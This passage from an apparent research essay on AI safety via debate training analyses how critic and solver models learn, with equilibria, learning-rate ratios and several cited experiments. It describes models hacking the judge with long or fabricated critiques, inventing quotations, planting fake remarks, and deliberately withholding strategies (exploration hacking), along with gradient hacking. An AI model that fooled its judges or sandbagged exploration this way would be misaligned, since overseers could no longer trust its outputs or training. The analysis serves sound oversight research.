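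The judge's performance was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.63. If Alice then becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts all 70 correct solutions and 28 of the wrong ones, it drops to 0.22, even though 72% of the verdicts are still right. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

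This stability would be valuable to a developer without an answer key, because they could not tell when accuracy had peaked and they should stop training.

The comparison uses three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the checker. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate reaches the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence.

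A more serious doubt is that Alice might have avoided the trick only because she learned too slowly to reach it. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice. Per step, she may have learned between a quarter and an eighth as fast as in the baseline. Even at a quarter of the speed, she would need a run 20% longer than the baseline's to reach the point where 90% of baseline solutions contained fake remarks. The paper doesn't report a baseline at the lower learning rate.

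Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, though. In debate, Alice's accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the run and didn't decline after that. If debate had only slowed learning down, her accuracy should have started to fall soon after its peak, as in the baseline.

### Why Bob needed a word limit

In the preliminary runs, Bob almost always won with long critiques, which harmed Alice's training as well as the verdicts. If all of her solutions to a problem lose, training does not favour the correct ones.

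Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. Bob's prompt included the limit, and he lost some reward for every word over it. Training and peak accuracy were similar under all three limits. With 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the debates, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

A word limit balances the debate by removing moves from the game, so unlike a change in learning speed, it changes the payoff f and where the equilibria are. Slowing Bob's learning instead would have left long critiques rewarding, and he would probably have learned to write them later. However, some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues consider this a serious drawback of the limit, but they also think that without some restriction on the players, debate training will usually end in judge hacking.

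The lower learning rate didn't change the balance between the debaters, because they share one set of weights and so were slowed equally. In the miniature debate with f = −x² + 5xy − y², cutting both learning rates from 0.01 to 0.0025 doesn't stop the players from cycling, but they complete about 19 cycles, instead of 5, before the loop doubles in size. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling, so the real debates either had some other source of stability or cycled too slowly for anyone to notice.

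When Alice and Bob received equal shares of the training, Bob seems to have stopped improving after roughly 25% of the run, while Alice kept improving until about 40%. Perhaps Bob had already found a good response to Alice, or he was stuck.

Two further experiments suggest that the judge was limiting Bob's progress. In both, Alice's weights stayed frozen and Bob learned from the true answers. He became reasonably good at saying whether a solution was correct, but his reward rose only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's feedback was too noisy or that the judge was too hard to persuade. If so, extra updates might do little for Bob, because he could already learn to recognise errors but struggled to get the judge to believe him. However, the task of convincing the judge also required him to defend correct solutions, which he never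 has to do in an ordinary debate.

In the ordinary debates, one version of Bob's prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded, because conceding earned him no reward. Some of his criticism was still useful. In one debate with a 100-word limit, Alice's answer depended on a value that the variables couldn't reach. Bob pointed this out, and the judge checked it and ruled against her. In another, he invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

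### What a rebuttal adds

In preliminary runs, letting Alice answer the critique made no difference with the standard judge. It helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob exploited this weaker judge by making up quotations from Alice's solutions and accusing her of misreading the problem. Even so, the judge's verdicts were more reliable with his critiques than without them, and more reliable still when Alice could reply. Alice's accuracy was also lowest without critiques and highest when she could reply. With a rebuttal, she was nearly as accurate under the weak judge as she was under the standard judge without one.

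In the rebuttals, Alice wrote in capital letters and accused Bob of dishonesty. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had read both sides, perhaps because each side answered the other's bluster.

Each debate trains the model on one randomly chosen turn, so adding a rebuttal also raised Alice's share of the training from half to two-thirds. The runs that did best with a weak judge therefore trained Alice twice as much as Bob, the opposite of what Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend for prover-estimator debate. This is poor evidence against their advice, because the effect of the changed shares can't be separated from the effect of the rebuttal itself. Alice's extra training also went entirely into rebuttals, while her solutions and Bob's critiques still got equal shares.

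Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the debaters to mislead the judge. They prompted Alice to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, but she soon learned to ignore the prompt during training, and her peak accuracy was close to that of an ordinary Alice. In one variant with the weak judge, they prompted Bob to mislead too, and he kept fabricating errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did against an ordinary Bob.

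### When Bob fools the judge and Alice improves anyway

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also found that verdicts got worse while answers got better, in an independent experiment reported in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, on the harder problems in a standard mathematics dataset. The judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and the original Qwen model in others. In the shorter format, Alice proposes a solution and Bob criticises it. In the longer one, Alice then replies and Bob makes a final statement. Each training step used 512 debates, with equal numbers of samples from the two roles.

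With Llama as the judge, training through debate made Alice more accurate than training without a critic, but less accurate than training on the true answers. With Qwen as the judge, all the methods gave similar results, because that judge could distinguish right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

In the longer format, however, the Llama judge's verdicts deteriorated sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Bob had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. He often began by saying that the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in his final statement, when Alice could no longer answer. The same thing happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

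Alice could keep learning because her training depends on how her solutions compare with one another. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and Bob's denunciations reduce these rates to 30% and 10%. If half of Alice's solutions are correct, a correct one used to score 0.25 above her average and now scores 0.1 above it. Training still pushes her towards correct answers, but more weakly, so noise in the verdicts matters more. She would learn nothing if Bob reduced both rates to zero.

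Wells and colleagues mainly blame two features of their game. Bob always gains by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, and he always has the last word. But Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had both features, and its judge performed well. The most obvious difference is the word limit, and Bob's behaviour without one suggests that it mattered. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and harder problems. They argue that the Qwen model had nearly mastered its dataset, which led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

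The results from Wells and colleagues should carry less weight than the DeepMind ones. They come from a single random seed, and the team acknowledges putting more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. The team also didn't do a run with an untrained critic, so we can't tell from the experiment whether training Bob contributed to Alice's improvement.

### Does training Bob help?

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, studied this balance without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge read each solution with each critique and gave a probability that the solution was correct. They imitated a better-trained Bob by drawing m critiques of a solution and keeping the one that lowered this probability most. They imitated a better-trained Alice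 by drawing n solutions and keeping the one with the highest probability after Bob's attack.

Suppose half of the critiques of a solution leave it with a score of 0.6 and the other half with 0.1. A critique chosen at random gives Alice an average score of 0.35. The better of two critiques lowers that average to 0.225, and the best of ten lowers it to almost exactly 0.1. Since m and n can vary separately, this method is the closest any of these studies comes to giving one debater more training than the other.

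Gould and colleagues tested 28 questions involving programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, even though the judge gave them higher scores. Adding an unselected critique corrected this, but increasing m from one to ten made almost no further difference to Alice's accuracy on any of the three kinds of question. They don't conclude that a better Bob is useless, because their estimates become noisier as the selection gets stricter and they could easily have missed a small benefit.

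The averages also hide large differences between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, a stronger Bob helped by finding inputs on which Alice's program failed. In one case, Bob checked several small inputs in a weak critique and concluded that her formula was right on all of them, which left her with a score of 0.59. In a stronger critique, he claimed that the formula gave 6 for one of these inputs when the correct answer was 4, and her score fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, so Bob had found a real failure but got the arithmetic wrong, and the judge didn't notice. On another question, even the strongest critic couldn't find a failing input, and selecting for stronger critiques made Alice less accurate.

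According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, but picking the most damaging critique helped little, except on the programming questions when Alice could reply. Averaging helps because it reduces noise. If each score has a random error of 0.2, the average of ten has an error of about 0.06. A developer could therefore improve Alice's training signal by sampling several critiques of each solution, even if Bob never became a better critic.

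Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic, Bob, alongside Alice. In their preliminary runs, training Alice against a frozen Bob worked no better than the baseline and sometimes worse. They give no figures for these runs and don't say which model they used as the frozen critic.

Both findings could be right, because reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on Alice than best-of-n selection does. Suppose one in a thousand of her solutions contains a trick that fools the frozen Bob and the judge. Only about 2% of sets of 20 solutions will include it, and best-of-n selection starts afresh with every question. Reinforcement learning carries over what worked on earlier questions and can turn a rare trick into a habit, as it did with the fake remarks in the baseline. A frozen Bob may therefore be good enough while Alice's behaviour stays close to what it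 was, but may fail once she has adapted to him.

Kenton and colleagues suggest why such habits spread so easily. When they trained on only a fifth of their problems, the gains in the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than the gains in mathematical skill. They suggest that this is because the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every problem, while each problem may need different mathematics. This would also favour Bob, whose long critiques worked regardless of what Alice had written.

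### How much better than the judge does Bob have to be?

The critic's ability may also explain why untrained critics helped in one study and not in the other. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with consultancy for five pairs of models, again without training any of them. In their debates, the critic could agree or disagree with Alice's answer. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in cases where it reached a correct verdict:

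| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

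The gains in the last two rows are not statistically significant, and the gain in the first row falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is after reading the answer alone, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of repeating it. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was not meaningfully better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Since both conditions failed in the same two pairs, five pairs are too few to show which one matters more.

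The results depended on the gap between the critic and the judge. They could not be predicted from whether the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, a more obvious measure, because this was true in all five pairs, including the two where debate failed.

When debate helped, it was mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The share it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected hardly changed. Rebuttals changed very few verdicts, which fits what Kenton and colleagues found with their standard judge.

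The gap in ability between debater and judge could account for the disagreement over frozen critics. Sonnet 4.6 was considerably stronger than the judges it faced. In the mathematics debates, the model began at about the judge's level, so a critic frozen at that level might have given the judge little new information. If Bob keeps learning, he can become better than the judge at solving problems. But that doesn't necessarily make him better at spotting wrong solutions, and Kenton and colleagues don't report whether the model had that advantage at the start of training.

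Training can also make a critic's objections harder for the judge to check. The critics that Elasky and colleagues studied had nothing to gain from a false objection, since they were free to agree with Alice. Bob in the Qwen experiment, however, was rewarded only when the judge rejected Alice's solution, and he learned to make accusations so general that they gave the judge little to check. More training could therefore make Bob better at recognising errors while making his critiques less useful.

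### What the runs imply about Bob's speed

The training experiments have either split training equally between the debaters, frozen Bob or Alice, or given Alice two-thirds of the training because of her rebuttals. None has given Bob two, five or ten updates for each of Alice's while both are learning. None has used separate learning rates either, which would be difficult while the debaters share their weights.

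In the mathematics debates, Alice kept her accuracy under the equal split, with a word limit and small steps, so stable training doesn't always require a high timescale ratio. A higher ratio might have produced a better Alice, or it might have made things worse, since Bob quickly learned to exploit the judge when he had the chance. The failure of the frozen critics suggests that Bob has to learn at some speed, but it doesn't show whether five updates would work better than one.

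Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave their advice for a Bob who only states probabilities. The critics in these experiments all write free text, which gives them ways to sway the judge that an estimator lacks. Even a clear result about how fast these critics learn might not apply to prover-estimator debate.

Finding out on a small scale would be fairly cheap. Wells and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps in their longer format cost about $250, so running four settings three times each would cost roughly $3,000. Generating new debates for every extra Bob update would multiply that several times, but the total would still be far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

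## Which debater should learn faster, and would that make the answers honest?

Bob should usually learn faster than Alice if the aim is to make her honest, because she then faces competent criticism before each of her updates. But a faster Bob won't make her honest if he never tries the argument that would expose her. He can even make her less honest if the judge's mistakes hurt true answers more than false ones.

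### The case for each choice

When Bob learns slowly, Alice trains against a nearly fixed opponent. Irving, now chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, used Go to illustrate the danger in a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. A Go program that trains only to beat an opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that work only against weak play, then loses badly to a strong opponent. Irving, an amateur player, noticed the same bad habits in his own play after too many games against weaker people. A fast-learning Bob would punish such habits before training could reinforce them.

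The drawback is that five Bob updates for every Alice update can require six times as many verdicts. Irving thinks the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and that a temporary pause in AI development could allow time for methods two to ten times slower. Companies racing each other would find a sixfold increase harder to accept.

A faster Alice, however, could produce a better Bob. Take the debate with two lies again, where an honest Alice wins 70% of the time, but let Bob divide his capacity so that he catches lie 1 with probability y and lie 2 with probability 1 − y. Suppose he starts at y = 0.1. A fast Alice tells lie 1, which wins 90% of the time, and Bob slowly raises y because he keeps losing. Once y passes 0.3, both lies win less than 70% of the time, so she becomes honest and he has no reason to change y further. If y later drifts below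 0.3, she starts lying again, which leads him to raise it again.

A fast Bob concentrates on whichever lie is more common. At y = 1 he always catches lie 1 and never catches lie 2, so Alice starts telling lie 2, Bob switches to y = 0, and she returns to lie 1. Each lie wins only about half the time, so she gradually lies less. She can end up nearly honest in this case too, but only because Bob keeps switching. If the developer froze him at y = 1, lie 2 would win every time.

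The better choice therefore depends partly on which debater the developer wants to keep. A company that deploys Alice and discards Bob needs only an honest Alice. Buhl and colleagues would continue debate training at regular intervals during deployment, so they would still need Bob. A Bob who already deters both lies would be useful between updates, when he can't adapt.

But making Alice learn faster improves Bob only if a single strategy of his can deter all of her lies. If she had twenty possible lies and he had room for five refutations, lying would still win 75% of the time, so she would never become honest. In the miniature debate, where Bob had to favour one refutation over the other, Alice was also almost never honest when she learned faster.

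Equal speeds make most sense when the two roles are the same, with each debater defending an answer and a coin toss deciding who speaks first. Swapping the debaters' weights then swaps their rewards. If we measure f from an even split, f(x, y) = −f(y, x), so max-min is the negative of min-max. Either debater gives up the same amount by leading, so commitment order gives no reason to favour one of them. One set of weights can also play both sides, without separate learning rates. Training may still not settle, because rock-paper-scissors is symmetric too, and players who keep countering each other's last move cycle through the same moves.

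### Why prover-verifier games favour a different leader

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) seems to recommend the opposite of what Brown-Cohen and colleagues do. In its game, a prover sends one message about a yes-or-no question and a weaker verifier answers it. The verifier learns from the correct answers. The prover argues for yes whatever the truth is.

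They wanted a reliable protocol, meaning that some prover can convince the verifier of every true yes and no prover can convince it of a false one. They considered eight versions of the game, which differ in who picks a policy first and when the players see the question:

| Order | Are the equilibria reliable protocols? |
|---|---|
| Verifier picks first and sees the question later (two versions) | Yes, and every reliable protocol is an equilibrium |
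| Both pick at once and see the question later | Not always, though every reliable protocol is an equilibrium |
| Prover picks first, then the verifier, then both see the question | No, because the prover hides information |
| Verifier sees the question before picking (four versions) | No, because the verifier can just pick the policy that gives the right answer |

When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, they can get stuck. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover has no reason to send useful ones, and if the messages are useless, the verifier is right to ignore them.

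A prover that picks first does worse by being informative. Suppose the answer to half the questions is yes, and the prover sends a proof whenever one exists. The verifier learns that a missing proof means no, so it gives yes a probability of zero on questions without one. The prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of yes, so it becomes infinite. If the prover sends the same blank message every time, the verifier can't do better than 50%, and the penalty is only 0.69.

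Unlike the prover, Alice can choose which answer to defend, so she can say no when no is correct. The prover has to defend yes even then, and can benefit only by confusing the verifier. In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice with stable arguments also has a guaranteed payoff against every Bob, so being informative doesn't hurt her when she commits first.

Bob also differs from the verifier, which decides the answer and learns from the correct answers. In debate the judge decides, and Bob learns to win its verdict. If anything, the judge in the mathematics debates takes the verifier's place as leader, because its weights are fixed before either debater starts training. The 2021 theorem supports choosing a judge that is hard to fool, but it doesn't show whether Bob should commit before Alice.

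It also depends on restrictions that may not hold for neural networks. The prover has to be deterministic, and the verifier can only mix deterministic rules. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, prove that without such restrictions a protocol can be reliable without being an equilibrium with the verifier as leader, and vice versa.

### A slow prover is not always a leader

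Anil and colleagues found that training the verifier faster helped, even though a fast verifier should make the prover the leader, and that order fails. The game isn't zero-sum, because both players want the same verdict when the answer is yes. A slow prover that follows its ordinary gradient therefore behaves differently from one that anticipates the verifier's response.

They show this in a toy task where the prover can send a proof of yes, an admission of no, or a blank message, and can't fake the first two. Let a be the share of yes questions on which it sends the proof and b the share of no questions on which it sends the admission. Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and the verifier has already adapted, with a little smoothing to avoid probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 (λ = 0.05 in their formula). The prover's ordinary slope in a is

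−log(1 + 0.5/0.55) ≈ −0.65,

so gradient descent raises a and the prover sends more proofs. The look-ahead term adds 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.91, which makes the slope +0.26, and the prover sends fewer. More proofs make a blank message look more suspicious, and that costs the prover votes on the no questions. A prover that ignores this effect ends up sending every proof it can, while one that takes it into account ends up sending only blank messages.

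In a zero-sum debate, by contrast, a slow Alice does act as the leader. When the rewards don't add up to a constant, a developer can't assume that a result about leaders also applies to slow learners.

The best ratio also varied between tasks. In the toy task, Anil and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 verifier updates for each prover update and settled on five, which made training more consistent. In an image task, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign but could process only part of the picture, so the prover had to direct it to the right part. For this task, one verifier update per prover update worked just as well. They also gave the prover extra updates, up to 15 at a time, once the verifier's accuracy had stayed above 75% for a while.

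This schedule is sensible because a fast verifier is less likely to start ignoring the prover early on, and a fast prover can later find the weaknesses that remain. After this training, Anil and colleagues froze the image verifier and trained the prover further to fool it. Every yes the verifier gave was still correct, while a verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover was fooled every time. These are the best results from four runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. A similar schedule might suit debate, with a fast Bob at first and a fast Alice later to expose the gaps in his criticism.

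### When Bob never finds the refutation

Suppose Alice has a lie that wins 90% of the time against every objection Bob has tried, while honesty wins 70%. A better objection would cut the lie's win rate to 10%, but Bob writes it only once in a million critiques. If Bob gets one update for each of Alice's 500, with 64 debates per update, he learns from 32,000 debates and has about a 3% chance of writing the better objection at least once. With five updates for each of Alice's, he learns from 160,000 debates and the chance rises to 15%.

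So extra updates help a little, as long as each uses new debates, but a higher learning rate leaves the objection's chance of appearing at 3%. Even if it appears once, that one success may raise its probability too little for Bob to use it again soon.

Most of the time, then, Bob just gets better at using the objections he already knows. His reward levels off, and Alice has no reason to stop lying because her lie is her best policy against this Bob, so the pair looks like an equilibrium. The developer could freeze Alice and train Bob for longer, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, but Alice's reward probably wouldn't fall, because Bob would still be searching in the same places.

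Bob might also avoid the objection on purpose. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model holds back a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training doesn't reinforce it. A debater might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it. More sampling can turn up a rare argument but may never turn up one Bob is deliberately withholding.

Buhl and colleagues suggest having a trusted model write many critiques and keeping the best. If the best of 1,000 critiques holds the lie to 60% while Bob holds it only to 90%, Bob has either failed to find a better critique or is hiding one. But if the trusted model also writes the winning objection only once in a million tries, 1,000 critiques have only a 0.1% chance of including it. Buhl and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict how much Bob could gain by exploring further, and looking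 in the weights for signs of unexplored strategies. They strongly expect that new methods for inspecting a model's internals will be necessary.

Prover-estimator debate makes Bob's search easier in one respect. If he gives a claim a probability of 0.8 when 0.6 would be right, and Alice says "too high", he would lose slightly less by saying 0.79. Training can follow this slope, whereas a critic who has almost found a refutation may get no reward. Bob still has to learn which claims deserve lower probabilities, and the slope helps him only with the kinds of claims Alice brings up. Even so, Irving, who co-wrote the protocol, said in the 2026 interview that there is no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

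### When the judge is wrong

More training for Bob can lead Alice away from the truth if it teaches him to exploit the judge. Suppose the judge distrusts long solutions, and that on some set of problems the correct solutions are long while the tempting wrong ones are short. Here are some invented chances that Alice wins:

| | Bob checks the mathematics | Bob complains that it is hard to follow |
|---|---|---|
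| Alice is correct but long | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Alice is wrong but short | 0.5 | 0.4 |

As long as Bob checks the mathematics, Alice does better by being correct. But Bob does better by complaining, whichever kind of solution she gives, and once he learns this, she does better with a short wrong answer. The only equilibrium is for Alice to give a short wrong answer and Bob to complain, and they reach it whichever of them commits first. Training Bob faster only gets them there sooner. In this case, Alice would have stayed honest if Bob had never learned to complain.

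Not every error by the judge does this. In the Qwen experiment, Alice kept improving even as the judge rejected more and more good solutions. The outcome depends on whether a true answer still wins more often than a false one against a fully trained Bob. A developer can measure this on questions with known answers before deciding to give Bob more updates, although the result may not carry over to questions where nobody knows the answer.

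In prover-estimator debate, the judge's errors can grow as they pass from subclaims up to the original question. Bob's best response is to predict the judge's verdicts, right or wrong. If the judge's probabilities for the final subclaims are off by 0.05 in a consistent direction, then by the definition of stability the error can reach 0.05ρ one level up, and 0.05ρᵈ after d levels. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, that is 0.4. This is the worst case, but it means a judge can look accurate on small subclaims and still lead to wrong answers.

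Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones. For example, Alice could use a word in different senses in two subclaims. Each subclaim would be true when read alone, so a judge who sees only one of them couldn't notice the trick. Cross-examination could expose it, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. If Bob lowered his probability for a subclaim because of the trick, he would lose when the judge ruled that the subclaim was true. Buhl and colleagues hope that later protocols will combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate, and that debaters could be allowed to block kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge.

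A frozen judge also becomes easier to exploit as both debaters improve. Irving argues that anyone who optimises for long enough against a reward function or a Go opponent of fixed strength will find where it differs from what they wanted. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four oversight games, including debate, in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate succeeded most often of the four at a given gap in ability, but its success rate fell too. Kenton and colleagues accept this risk because a frozen judge can score answers that nobody can check automatically, which most other self-play training for language models can't do.

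### What the safety case needs

Buhl and colleagues want to show that debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. They divide this into three claims, and a faster Bob mainly helps with the second:

| Claim | Evidence they propose | Does a faster Bob help? |
|---|---|---|
| An efficient pair of debaters exists at an approximate global equilibrium | A mathematical proof | No |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Smaller and smaller gains, and outputs that look reasonable | Yes, if equal speeds were causing cycles |
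| This local equilibrium is approximately global | Exploration guarantees, which don't exist yet | A little, if he sees more debates |

In the first claim, "efficient" means that Bob needs at most a polynomial factor more computation than Alice. The protocol determines whether such a pair exists, and no training schedule can change that.

For the second, shrinking gains are weak evidence, because average rewards can hide the honesty cycle. If tests against older and newer opponents show a cycle, it is reasonable to try raising Bob's learning rate.

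The third claim has the least support. As weak evidence, Buhl and colleagues point out that a computer can quickly find the equilibrium of a Stackelberg game small enough to write out as a table, but they acknowledge that debate isn't such a game. They guess that exploration hacking is the main obstacle, but call this mostly a hunch and offer no evidence. They also lack good evidence that gradient training won't get stuck at a poor local solution. They assume that the model isn't capable enough for gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training.

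They call the missing exploration guarantees "a major gap". The theorem that limits Alice's error rate in prover-estimator debate can't fill it, because it applies only once the debaters are near a global equilibrium. Exploration guarantees would help much less with an unreliable judge, since a Bob who explored thoroughly would find more ways to fool it.

In his interview, Irving describes three ways training could go. The model could start close enough to good behaviour for training to pull it closer, it could start too far away and drift towards worsening reward hacking, or the training method could have no good equilibrium. Irving hopes for a method where the starting point matters and developers can arrange a good one, but he doesn't claim to know which case we are in. Having Bob learn faster might help in the first two cases, because the ratio of learning speeds can change which equilibrium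 training reaches, but it can't help in the third, where there is no good equilibrium to reach.

At a conference in August 2026, Irving also debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for decades. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), posted in November, they start with how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. That dispute is much broader than whether debate training finds an honest equilibrium. Someone could agree with Irving about alignment and still think that gradient training will miss the honest equilibrium of a particular protocol.

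### Remedies that don't need a faster player

A pool of past Bobs can keep forgotten refutations in use. In the debate with two lies, Alice stays honest as long as at least 30% of the pool can give each refutation, even if the latest Bob has forgotten one of them.

With a large pool, however, Alice may rarely face a newly discovered refutation. If only the latest of twenty Bobs can refute a third lie, that lie wins 95% of the time against the pool. Using the latest Bob in half of the debates, and a random draw from the whole pool in the rest, reduces this to 47.5%. But then, if the latest Bob has forgotten a refutation, 60% of the pool must know it to keep Alice honest. Old Bobs may also be weak enough to teach Alice the bad habits that Irving warns about. And a pool doesn't help with a refutation that no Bob has found.

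Regret minimisation uses the whole history of play more systematically. A player's regret is how much more they would have won if they had stuck to the one choice that worked best overall. Suppose Bob always prepares for the lie Alice has told most often so far, and for lie 1 if there is a tie. Alice can predict this and tell the other lie each time. After 100 debates he has caught none of her lies. Preparing for lie 1 every time would have caught 50, so his regret is 50. If he adds enough random noise to the counts before choosing, she can't predict him, and he catches about half.

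Chen and colleagues study algorithms that work this way. With N possible statements and T rounds, a player's average regret falls in proportion to √(ln N / T). If N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ln N is about 693 and, ignoring constant factors, average regret drops to 0.05 after roughly 280,000 rounds. Without the noise, no efficient algorithm can guarantee regret much below √N, and that guarantee is useless for a game this large.

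A debater with low regret can still lie often. The guarantee covers a player's average policy, so a developer would have to save every version of Alice and draw one at random for each question. If both debaters have an average regret of 0.05 in the debate with two lies, this average Alice could do up to 0.1 worse than an honest one against her worst opponent. An Alice who lies half of the time, splitting her lies evenly between the two, is within that limit because she wins at least 60% of debates, compared with 70% for an honest Alice. Limiting her to lying 5% of the time would take a hundred times as many rounds, or about 28 million.

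Hazan (2023), a co-author of this work, said in the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization* that the algorithm was not yet practical. Hazan was more hopeful about borrowing the idea of adding noise, for example to the judge's probabilities or to the scores a debater uses to choose its next word. In the group's early experiments, adding noise improved debates in some settings. But the theory assumes a best-response oracle, which would already have found the refutation that Bob is missing.
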